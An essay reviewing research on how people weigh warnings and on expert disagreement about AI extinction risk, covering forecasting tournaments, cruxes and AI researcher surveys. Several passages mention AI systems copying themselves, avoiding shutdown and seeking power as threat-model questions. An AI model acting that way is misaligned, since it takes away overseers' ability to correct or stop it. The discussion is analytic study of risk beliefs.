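People also seem more willing to believe a statement if it is about a danger. In *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014) worded each of ten facts both as a hazard and as a benefit. A pair might be "Five per cent of heart attacks are fatal" and "95 per cent of heart attacks are not fatal". Each volunteer saw one version of each fact and rated how likely it was to be true, from 1 to 7. Among 202 Americans, hazards averaged 4.74 and benefits 4.34. In a second study of 977 people, the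 averages were 4.59 and 4.16. Fessler and colleagues report effects of 0.55 and 0.58 standard deviations, though their own averages and standard deviations give slightly under 0.5. Either way, the effect is moderate, and differences between the facts can't explain it because both versions described the same facts.

Samore found the same bias in two of the three studies in his thesis, *The Effect of Induced Fear on Culturally Transmitted Credulity Assessments*, which Fessler supervised. He had expected people to believe more warnings if he frightened them first, but his results did not support this. He could not tell whether the idea was wrong or his methods had not frightened people enough.

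Fessler and colleagues argue that the bias exists because our ancestors usually had more to lose by ignoring a true warning than by heeding a false one, as in the theory about false alarms mentioned earlier. Neither mistake is consistently worse when the news is about benefits.

If people believe warnings more easily, warnings should also be common among the stories that survive. Fessler and colleagues collected 220 popular urban legends and asked seven students whether each described a hazard, a benefit or both. Hazards appeared in 78 per cent of the students' judgments and benefits in 24 per cent. For 219 supernatural beliefs from 60 cultures, the figures were 62 and 42 per cent. The legends were untrue by definition, so false alarms can evidently spread widely. But the researchers didn't compare them with popular true stories, which may describe hazards just as often.

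### Passing warnings on

Blaine and Boyer (2018), in *Origins of sinister rumors*, studied how people repeat warnings, which is a separate question from whether they believe them. The study used a version of the children's game in which each player whispers a message to the next. According to ACSH, an American group that often criticises health scares, volunteers read eight sentences about a product such as hair dye or running shoes. Two mentioned a danger, two mentioned some other drawback, and four were neutral. A first group of 25 people chose seven sentences to pass on, a second group of 25 chose six of those, and so on for five rounds.

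The dangers survived best, even when the text called them rare or put their probability at 2 per cent. They even survived slightly better than good features that the product had 95 per cent of the time. When Blaine and Boyer asked people which statements they wanted to know more about, they chose an improbable danger 63 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for other drawbacks and 34 per cent for likely benefits.

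This isn't necessarily a mistake. A 2 per cent chance of a bad reaction to a hair dye may well be more worth mentioning than a 95 per cent chance of an even colour. To show that people pass on too many warnings, a study would have to compare the harm each could prevent with the trouble it would cause.

Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, found that the preference for threatening details depends on how people pass a story on. He had 1,080 people in Britain retell short stories in chains of three. People retained more of a story when it contained a threatening detail rather than a neutral one. He then asked 1,200 other people whether they would share the same stories online. They were not clearly more willing to share the threatening version, either anonymously or with friends, although they preferred a negative story to a neutral one.

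Memory could explain part of this, since people have to remember a story to retell it but not to share it. It can't explain Blaine and Boyer's results, because their volunteers chose sentences from a text. But those volunteers had to pass something on, whereas Acerbi's could refuse and agreed to share in only about 22 per cent of cases. People may mention a danger first when they talk about a product, even if the danger isn't enough to start them talking. Acerbi's negative result is also rather weak evidence, because he used only one pair of stories for each kind of content and measured what people said they would do.

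### Preferences for optimism

People can think less of someone for being pessimistic. Helweg-Larsen, Sadeghian and Webb (2002), in *The Stigma of Being Pessimistically Biased*, report two experiments in which participants were less accepting of someone who thought they were more likely than their peers to experience bad events. Participants also assumed that such a person was hopeless, sad and depressed. Dickinson College's *The Downside of Showing Comparative Optimism*, a summary of this and later research, adds that observers attribute more good traits to optimists than to pessimists.

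These experiments are about people who expect to be unluckier than others. Someone who warns that AI could kill everybody expects the same fate for everyone, so the stigma may not apply to them. It might still apply if listeners dislike any pessimistic forecast, but that is a guess.

People also say that optimism is the right attitude. In *Prescribed Optimism*, Armor, Massey and Sackett (2008) gave 383 people stories about someone facing an investment, an application for an academic award, an operation or a dinner party. One third of them said what kind of prediction that person should make, on a scale from −4 (extremely pessimistic) through 0 (accurate) to +4 (extremely optimistic). Their average answer was +1.12, a large effect (0.93 standard deviations above accuracy). The rest said either what the character would predict or what they would predict themselves. Both groups averaged +0.82,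 so people apparently think that we are already too optimistic to be accurate and should be slightly more optimistic still.

Two teams repeated the experiment and got the same result. Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Do People Prescribe Optimism, Overoptimism, or Neither?*, suspected that the result depended on how people understood "optimistic". They asked half of 331 students the original question and the other half whether the character should underestimate, accurately estimate or overestimate her chance of success. On a scale from −2 to +2, the first half averaged +0.37, which favoured optimism, and the second half averaged −0.23, which favoured a slight underestimate. In later studies, people recommended feeling and thinking optimistically, but still not overestimating the odds.

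The optimism people recommend seems closer to a hopeful attitude, which is compatible with an accurate or even gloomy probability, so Armor and colleagues probably did not show that people want false forecasts. An AI researcher could state a 10 per cent chance of extinction and still be optimistic in this sense if she sounded determined to prevent it.

How much optimism people recommend also depends on timing and control. In Armor's study, the average answer, which combines what people recommended with what they expected, was 1.34 when the character could influence the outcome and 0.51 when they had little influence. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015) found that people recommended more optimism to someone carrying out a decision than to someone still making it. Participants believed that optimism helps when effort matters. In experiments testing this belief, optimism made people persist longer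 but improved their performance less than others had expected.

Sweeny, Carroll and Shepperd (2006), in *Is Optimism Always Best?*, reviewed when people give up their optimism. People tend to do so when an outcome is important or out of their control, when they can easily imagine it going badly, or when they expect news soon. Human extinction from AI meets only the first two of these conditions. It would matter more than almost anything and most people have no control over it, but it is hard to picture and nobody knows when to expect news.

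### Dire messages about the climate

Climate change resembles AI more closely than leeches or dinner parties do, because the danger is global and preventing it is expensive. In 2011 Matthew Feinberg, a psychologist, and Robb Willer, a sociologist, argued that dire warnings can make some people doubt that the climate is changing. They expected this reaction from people who believe the world is just, because climate change threatens children who did nothing to cause it.

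In one experiment, researchers measured how strongly 97 Berkeley students believed that the world is just. The students later read a news article that began with evidence for global warming and ended with either its terrible consequences or possible solutions. The dire ending made strong believers in a just world more sceptical about global warming. In a second experiment, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences that described the world as either just or unjust, then watched a video showing children in danger. Those given the just-world sentences were more sceptical and less willing to change how they lived.

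Both samples were small, and experiments that try to change people's outlook with scrambled sentences have often failed to replicate. Later studies give less reason to expect pessimistic messages to backfire. In 2016 Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding compared optimistic and pessimistic messages about growth in carbon emissions. The optimistic message made people feel less at risk and less distressed, and it motivated them less to reduce emissions than the pessimistic message did. People who frame a technology pessimistically often fear this kind of complacency.

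The psychologist Madalina Vlasceanu led a much larger test, published in 2024, of 11 short messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One of the 11 described the damage from climate change in a way meant to arouse negative emotions. It increased people's willingness to share climate information by about 12 per cent, more than any of the others. But even the one that most increased belief in climate change raised it by only about 2 per cent. Participants could also do a tedious task that paid for real trees. None of the 11 led them to do more of it, and several led them to do less.

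A gloomy message can make people talk about a danger without making them do anything demanding about it, so it is too simple to say that such messages either work or backfire.

### Ignoring danger in calm company

In all these experiments somebody states the danger in words, but the students in Latané and Darley's smoke experiment, published in 1968, had to decide for themselves whether there was any danger. The students, all men at Columbia University, thought they had come to discuss city life. Smoke appeared while they were filling in a questionnaire, and the experimenters waited six minutes for someone to report it.

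As mentioned earlier, 75 per cent of the 24 students who sat alone reported the smoke, compared with 38 per cent of groups of three. The second figure is even worse than it looks, because it means that in five of the eight groups none of the three students acted. If each student in a group had been as likely to act as a student alone, the chance that at least one of the three would report the smoke would be

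1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98.

Nearly all of the eight groups should have raised the alarm. Most of the students who sat with two unconcerned confederates kept working while coughing, rubbing their eyes and waving the fumes away.

Afterwards, the students who had stayed said they hadn't thought the smoke was dangerous. Some took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Their behaviour doesn't contradict the finding that people readily believe warnings, because nobody had given them an authoritative one and the others' calm suggested there was no danger. The experiment is small, particularly the version with confederates, and it concerns a danger people could see and escape by walking out. It doesn't show whether calm colleagues have as strong an effect on a scientist who has months to think about a scenario.

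### Messages about AI

The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms includes the psychological claim that people who hear about extinction will worry less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. In the first experiment, participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter. The third experiment used all three ratings.

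The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. The best support for the distraction argument came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The third experiment had more participants and showed no such drop. People in every group of that experiment also thought AI more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

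This is good evidence against the psychological claim, at least for the minutes after someone reads a few headlines. It is weaker evidence about politics, because participants can rate both kinds of danger highly, but a parliament that spends a week on extinction has one week less for biased algorithms. To test for that trade-off, researchers would need to track how legislators spend their time or make participants divide a fixed budget.

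The experiments also show no general backlash against talk of doom, since the headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe on average. There could still have been a backlash among a minority, such as people who believe in a just world, a group Feinberg and Willer studied.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) studied a longer and more personal kind of persuasion. In March 2026 Nate Soares spent about 13 minutes at Harvard presenting the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterward. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies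 could proceed largely unimpeded.

About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match both answers for 89 of them. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. People who said they had known less about the subject tended to change their answers more.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
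|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing about the subject, and moved up.)

Ten self-described experts are too few to show that the case for doom persuades beginners but not experts. If experts were just as likely to move up as people with a great deal of familiarity, 22 per cent of whom did, the chance that none of the ten would move up is 0.78¹⁰, or about 8 per cent, which is low but hardly remarkable. Only two experts moved down. People who already know the arguments also have less reason to change their minds when they hear them again, whether the arguments are good or bad.

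The event had no control group, so nobody knows how much the estimates would have moved after a talk by an optimist, or after an hour spent just thinking about the question. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction and already put its probability at around 50 per cent, while the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey answered 5 per cent to a similar question. Although the event's survey was anonymous, some people may have raised their estimates because they had just heard a speaker argue for high ones. People rated their own familiarity only after the talk, so someone who had learned a lot that evening might have decided that they had known little before, which would produce some of the pattern in the table. Soares, who gave the talk, also co-wrote the study and leads an institute that campaigns on this danger.

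Kestin and Soares acknowledge several of these problems. They also calculate that the upward shift is 3,734 times as likely under the best-fitting hypothesis as under the hypothesis that people were equally likely to move up or down. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the shift could have come from good arguments, social pressure, or hearing mainly one side. The study supports the conclusion that an evening with a persuasive pessimist can raise the estimates of people who come to hear him. We can't tell from it whether the new estimates were more accurate than the old ones, or whether they lasted until the following week.

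### Possible explanations for the mixed results

Some of the conflict arises because people answered different questions. In Boyer and Parren's fifth experiment, the same people thought the writer who gave a warning was more competent and less pleasant. A community could therefore respect a pessimist's knowledge and still prefer not to spend time with her. It could also want its leaders to sound hopeful without wanting them to get the odds wrong, as Miller and colleagues found. The experiments support these distinctions for products and personal hopes, but extending them to AI is conjecture.

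The size of the danger may also matter. Leeches are easy to imagine and a warning about them tells readers what to avoid, whereas extinction is vast and abstract and may not trigger the same habits of mind. The AI headlines did raise concern about catastrophe, so people don't simply shut out very large dangers. But none of these experiments varied only the size of the danger, so this explanation is also untested.

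A third possibility is that people welcome warnings when the precaution is easy and resist them when it is hard. In the experiments where readers favoured the bearer of bad news, they only had to avoid pressing a key or take the stew off the heat, whereas avoiding climate change means changing how people live. Vlasceanu's results fit this idea, since the gloomy message increased sharing, which takes little effort, while no message increased the tedious work people did to have trees planted. The results don't prove it, because sharing a message and doing a tedious task differ in other ways.

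Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay came closer to a direct test in 2014. They told Americans that scientists expected temperatures to rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and described either a free-market solution or government regulation. Of the Republicans who read about the free market, 55 per cent accepted that temperatures would rise that much, compared with 22 per cent of those who read about regulation. The evidence for warming was the same in both cases, so the remedy affected belief in the danger. But Republicans may have disliked regulation for its politics rather than its cost, in which case the result would be closer to cultural cognition than to the economy of precautions.

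For AI, researchers could give people the same extinction warning with either a cheap remedy, such as a duty to report accidents, or an expensive one, such as a ban on more capable systems. If the cost of the remedy affects whether people believe the warning, those who read about the ban should find extinction less likely. Dividing each group by political views would show whether people were reacting to the cost or to the kind of government the remedy requires.

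## Forecasting tournaments between worried and unworried experts

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 worried and unworried people tried to persuade each other. About half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill, offer money for good answers, and let the two groups converge, but they didn't.

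### Rewards for forecasts that nobody can check

Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. Forecasting tournaments ordinarily pay the people whose forecasts turn out to be right, but the organisers could not wait until 2100, and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the bonuses the organisers tried instead, which rewarded people for writing persuasive explanations and accurately guessing what other participants would predict.

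The institute wanted to know whether skill at guessing other people's answers is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasts. The participants who guessed best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is weak support for the optimists, because people tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone with an average opinion will guess the average well without knowing more than others about the risks up to 2100.

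The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, their estimates were 20 and 9 per cent. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), published by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports estimates for extinction caused by AI of 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters.

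In percentage points, experts and superforecasters disagreed about AI more than about any other danger, but the ratio between their estimates was nearly the same for nuclear war. Experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55 per cent, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074 per cent. For AI, the experts' estimate was about eight times as high. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease. Sjöberg had found a similar tendency to rate everything as risky, and part of the gap may come from this tendency rather than from arguments about AI.

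The percentages may depend on how the organisers asked for them. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, thought the effect would be smaller among experts and superforecasters, because experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. He is probably right, but even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups.

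### Four months of argument

Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. This is odd in theory, because the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people must agree on a probability if they start from the same assumptions and know each other's rationality and current probabilities. But real people rarely start from the same assumptions, and *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* singles out this condition as particularly doubtful.

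Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a less flattering explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no result will soon embarrass them. As support, they report that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

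The first of these findings has another explanation. Someone who believes that AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses people would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The superforecasters also did not risk being embarrassed soon by their 0.38 per cent estimate, since it will not be scored for decades.

Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning, and that their dozen teammates were mostly anonymous. Another doubted that comment threads could handle such a complex subject and had wanted to set up calls. One commenter noted that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, so the mixed teams lost much of their expert knowledge.

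Scientists who run joint studies with their opponents rarely abandon their theories either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of those who had tried such a collaboration said someone's beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Unlike the tournament's participants, who had mostly arguments to discuss, these scientists had new experimental results.

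### The first scores

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
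| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more, and both overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. The AI questions alone therefore don't show that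 experts are better forecasters.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject. The first assumes that nothing will change, and the second that the current trend will continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the first rule, but not the second.

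The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. This limits what we can learn about catastrophe from the scores. Someone who predicts every year that humanity will survive has a perfect record so far, and would be wrong only in the year humanity died out.

### Accuracy and long-run views

The institute found that people's accuracy on the 38 questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of various long-run risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. This is the most important result for anyone deciding whom to believe about extinction.

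A track record is the obvious way to choose between experts for people who can't check the arguments about AI, but the tournament scores don't favour either side. Optimists could prefer the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent because superforecasters predict better than other people, while pessimists could prefer the experts' 3 per cent because the experts saw the mathematical progress coming. The optimists would have had a strong case if the most accurate quarter of participants had given much lower estimates than the least accurate quarter, but this didn't happen. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued on mathematical grounds that a track record can't validate estimates of rare disasters.

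Forecasting skill may still be useful for long-run questions despite this result. Participants differed little in accuracy, which makes any correlation hard to detect, and luck affects a score based on 38 answers. Predicting three years ahead may also require different skills from predicting 78 years ahead. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, when researchers can check whether people who forecast well over eight years differ from other participants in their views about extinction.

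The disagreement may matter less for some decisions than for others. In the earlier decision-threshold example, a probability of either 0.38 or 3 per cent justifies the $10 billion precaution but not the $1 trillion one.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people, this time looking only at AI. It recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 experts who were worried about AI. The worried experts were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by the wider effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken AI risk seriously. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of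 Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours over eight weeks on reading, online discussion and video calls, and the median worried expert spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard.

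Laziness and misunderstanding explain little of this. The participants worked for a long time, and the institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, a reader who compared the summaries noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried position left out the worried group's own first point, that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. Harms made the same point with his example of surviving a hundred years with superintelligence, and someone who misses it will underestimate the pessimists' case.

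The two sides also agreed that powerful AI will probably arrive by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance, and the median worried expert 88 per cent, that by then AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. If a catastrophe requires such AI, we can divide each group's estimate of catastrophe by its probability that the AI arrives. The chance of catastrophe given such AI is then roughly 0.13 per cent for the sceptics and 23 per cent for the worried group, so nearly all the disagreement is about what happens after it arrives.

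### What a crux is worth

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. They looked mostly for questions that would resolve by 2030, so that people could learn something before 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown.

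To measure a crux, each person estimates how likely the answer is to be yes, and what their probability of catastrophe would be after a yes and after a no. Suppose a worried expert thinks that METR has a 40 per cent chance of finding these abilities. She would then put the catastrophe at 23 per cent, and otherwise at 18 per cent. Her present estimate has to be the average of the two, weighted by their chances:

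0.4 × 23 + 0.6 × 18 = 20 per cent.

If METR finds the abilities, her estimate will rise by 3 points, and if not, it will fall by 2. Her expected change is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4 points. An oracle that could tell her for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a 20 per cent chance of raising her estimate from 20 per cent by 80 points and an 80 per cent chance of lowering it by 20, an expected change of 32 points. By this simple measure, the crux is 7.5 per cent as informative as the oracle, and a question that would leave her estimate at 20 per cent whatever the answer is uninformative. In the actual project, at least half the participants in each group had a question that was at least 5 to 10 per cent as informative as an oracle.

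A crux can be informative for each side without bringing them together, so the institute also measured how far it should close the gap. Suppose a sceptic gives METR's finding only a 10 per cent chance, and would put the catastrophe at 1 per cent after a yes and 0.02 per cent after a no. His present estimate is then 0.12 per cent, which is 19.88 points below hers. After a yes the gap would be 22 points, and after a no it would be 17.98. If we take the average of their two probabilities, 25 per cent, as the chance of a yes, the expected gap is

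0.25 × 22 + 0.75 × 17.98 ≈ 18.99 points.

In this invented example, the crux should therefore close about 0.9 points of the gap, or 4.5 per cent. The real result was similar. One of the best cruxes the participants found should close about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the median pair, or roughly 5 per cent.

The expected narrowing comes entirely from their disagreement about what METR will find. If both sides had assigned the same probability to a yes, neither would expect the other's estimate to move in any particular direction, and the expected gap would stay at 19.88 points. So a good crux has to be a question on which the two sides make different predictions and whose answer would change at least one side's estimate. People often argue about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, but these turned out to be weak cruxes.

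Measuring the gap in percentage points also hides how much a sceptic's estimate can change. In the example, the sceptic multiplies his estimate by eight after a yes, yet the gap in points widens. The ratio between the two estimates, however, falls from about 170 to 23. The 5 per cent figure is therefore a fair summary of how far apart the groups would remain, but a poor guide to whether the sceptics would respond to evidence.

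One reader of the report also questioned the definition of dangerous abilities, because one of its criteria seemed much harder to meet than the others for advanced models that need specialised hardware. If that criterion alone led to an answer of "no", the answer would be less reassuring than it seemed.

### Explanations for the gap

The worried experts' best cruxes mostly concerned alignment, while the sceptics' concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems seek power in harmful ways. The institute noticed that theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the sceptics, who wanted to see the dangers demonstrated. The worried experts gave more weight to arguments with many steps.

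The worried experts' greater trust in long arguments could reflect a general difference in how people reason, or it could be specific to AI. One reader of the report suggested checking whether they also trust long arguments about other subjects. If they don't, they may be defending an idea they are attached to. Another reader thought the difference might follow from the positions themselves. A sceptic can point out that nothing like the predicted event has ever happened, whereas someone who predicts a break with the past has to explain in several steps why it will occur. That seems right, but a third reader replied that it doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable. The institute says it would like to study how trust in such arguments relates to forecasting accuracy.

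The groups also started from different views of how the world changes. The sceptics observed that it usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The worried group looked at what has happened when a more intelligent species arrived, as when humans drove large mammals to extinction on most continents. Both groups took an outside view but used different reference classes. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, the median worried expert said 2045 and the median sceptic 2450.

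With a longer period and a broader question, most of the disagreement disappeared. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that within 1,000 years AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The institute concludes that the groups disagree largely about timing. This is only partly established, because it changed the period and the list of bad outcomes together. If the sceptics' 30 per cent were spread at a constant rate over 1,000 years, the chance by 2100 would be

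1 − 0.7^0.077 ≈ 2.7 per cent.

That is more than 20 times their 0.12 per cent. Either they expect most of the danger after 2100, as their date of 2450 suggests, or most of their 30 per cent consists of outcomes less severe than an existential catastrophe. Asking them about existential catastrophe alone over 1,000 years would show which explanation is right.

Selection probably explains some of the results too. The institute chose the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, and people with settled, extreme views are the least likely to change their minds. Selection is a weaker explanation for the 2022 tournament, which did not pick participants for their views on AI. But about 42 per cent of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts' median may therefore be higher than that of AI researchers in general, whom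 other researchers have surveyed directly. One commenter suspected that experts who agree to spend months arguing about the end of the world are unusually open to strange ideas, which researchers could check with a personality test.

For both groups, one highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Following peers can be reasonable, but it can also start an information cascade towards alarm or away from it. The institute concluded that explicit arguments may have mattered less than worldviews that people find hard to put into words, or motives unrelated to the truth.

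### Faster progress and the open cruxes

Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

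The panel has kept underestimating AI. In a survey that ended on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a test of hard programming problems would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. As a reader pointed out, the test contained only 15 problems, which makes the score less impressive than it sounds. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had solved three between them.

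In April and May 2026 the panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos on 8 May, before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

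Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters underestimated it more than experts did, as in the tournament. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in this conclusion, though he also rates his own forecasts as too slow. However, the AI Futures Project reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the combined forecast in its survey for 2025 was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue.

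Superforecasters have responded to the evidence, raising their forecast of AI's importance in 2040 by 0.39 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. Experts raised theirs by 0.20. Superforecasters now expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than experts do. Yet 70 per cent of superforecasters think AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years will be positive, compared with 58 per cent of experts. That question is not about extinction, and these are not the 22 people from 2023. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that progress in AI's abilities is a weak crux, since people can accept that AI is advancing quickly and still be optimistic about its effects.

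Most of the 2023 cruxes will not resolve until 2030. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is relevant to the sceptics' demand for demonstrations, but it does not by itself settle the METR question, which concerns abilities such as self-copying and avoiding shutdown. The institute could learn a good deal by asking the original sceptics how much, if at all, the attack changed their estimates.

Such a follow-up would also test the method, which relies on people predicting how evidence would change their minds. If the sceptics of 2023 said that a demonstration would multiply their estimate by eight, and the estimate hardly moves when the demonstration comes, the crux mattered less than they thought. These conditional forecasts may be harder than ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting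 questions, but that the systems the institute tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional ones.

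## Surveys and interviews about why experts disagree on AI risk

Surveys take a few minutes to answer and reach thousands of people, whereas the forecasting projects required a lot of work from a small group. Surveys therefore give a better picture of how worried AI researchers are in general, but usually less detail about why.

### The extinction question

AI Impacts, a research group, has run a large survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 wave, which 2,778 people who had published in leading conferences or journals answered. In response to one question, 1,321 of them estimated how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median estimate was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent. *Large language models put existential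 risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 per cent of these estimates ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls that headlines reported the survey result as a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the question also covered outcomes short of extinction, so someone who expects people to survive under the permanent rule of machines would also give a high answer.

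AI Impacts collected the next survey wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median answer of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent for the same question. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers answered at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent answered at least 25 per cent.

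The doubled median exaggerates the change, since the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People like round numbers, so few answer 7 or 8 per cent. The median will therefore probably jump from 5 to 10 per cent if the share of researchers who answer 10 per cent or more rises from 49 to 51 per cent.

The answers also depend on wording. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers a version of the question about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10 per cent, twice the median for the general version. Losing control is only one way in which AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people saw the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine. DailyAI reports that the share of researchers who gave at least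 a 10 per cent chance ranged from 37.8 to 51.4 per cent, depending on the question.

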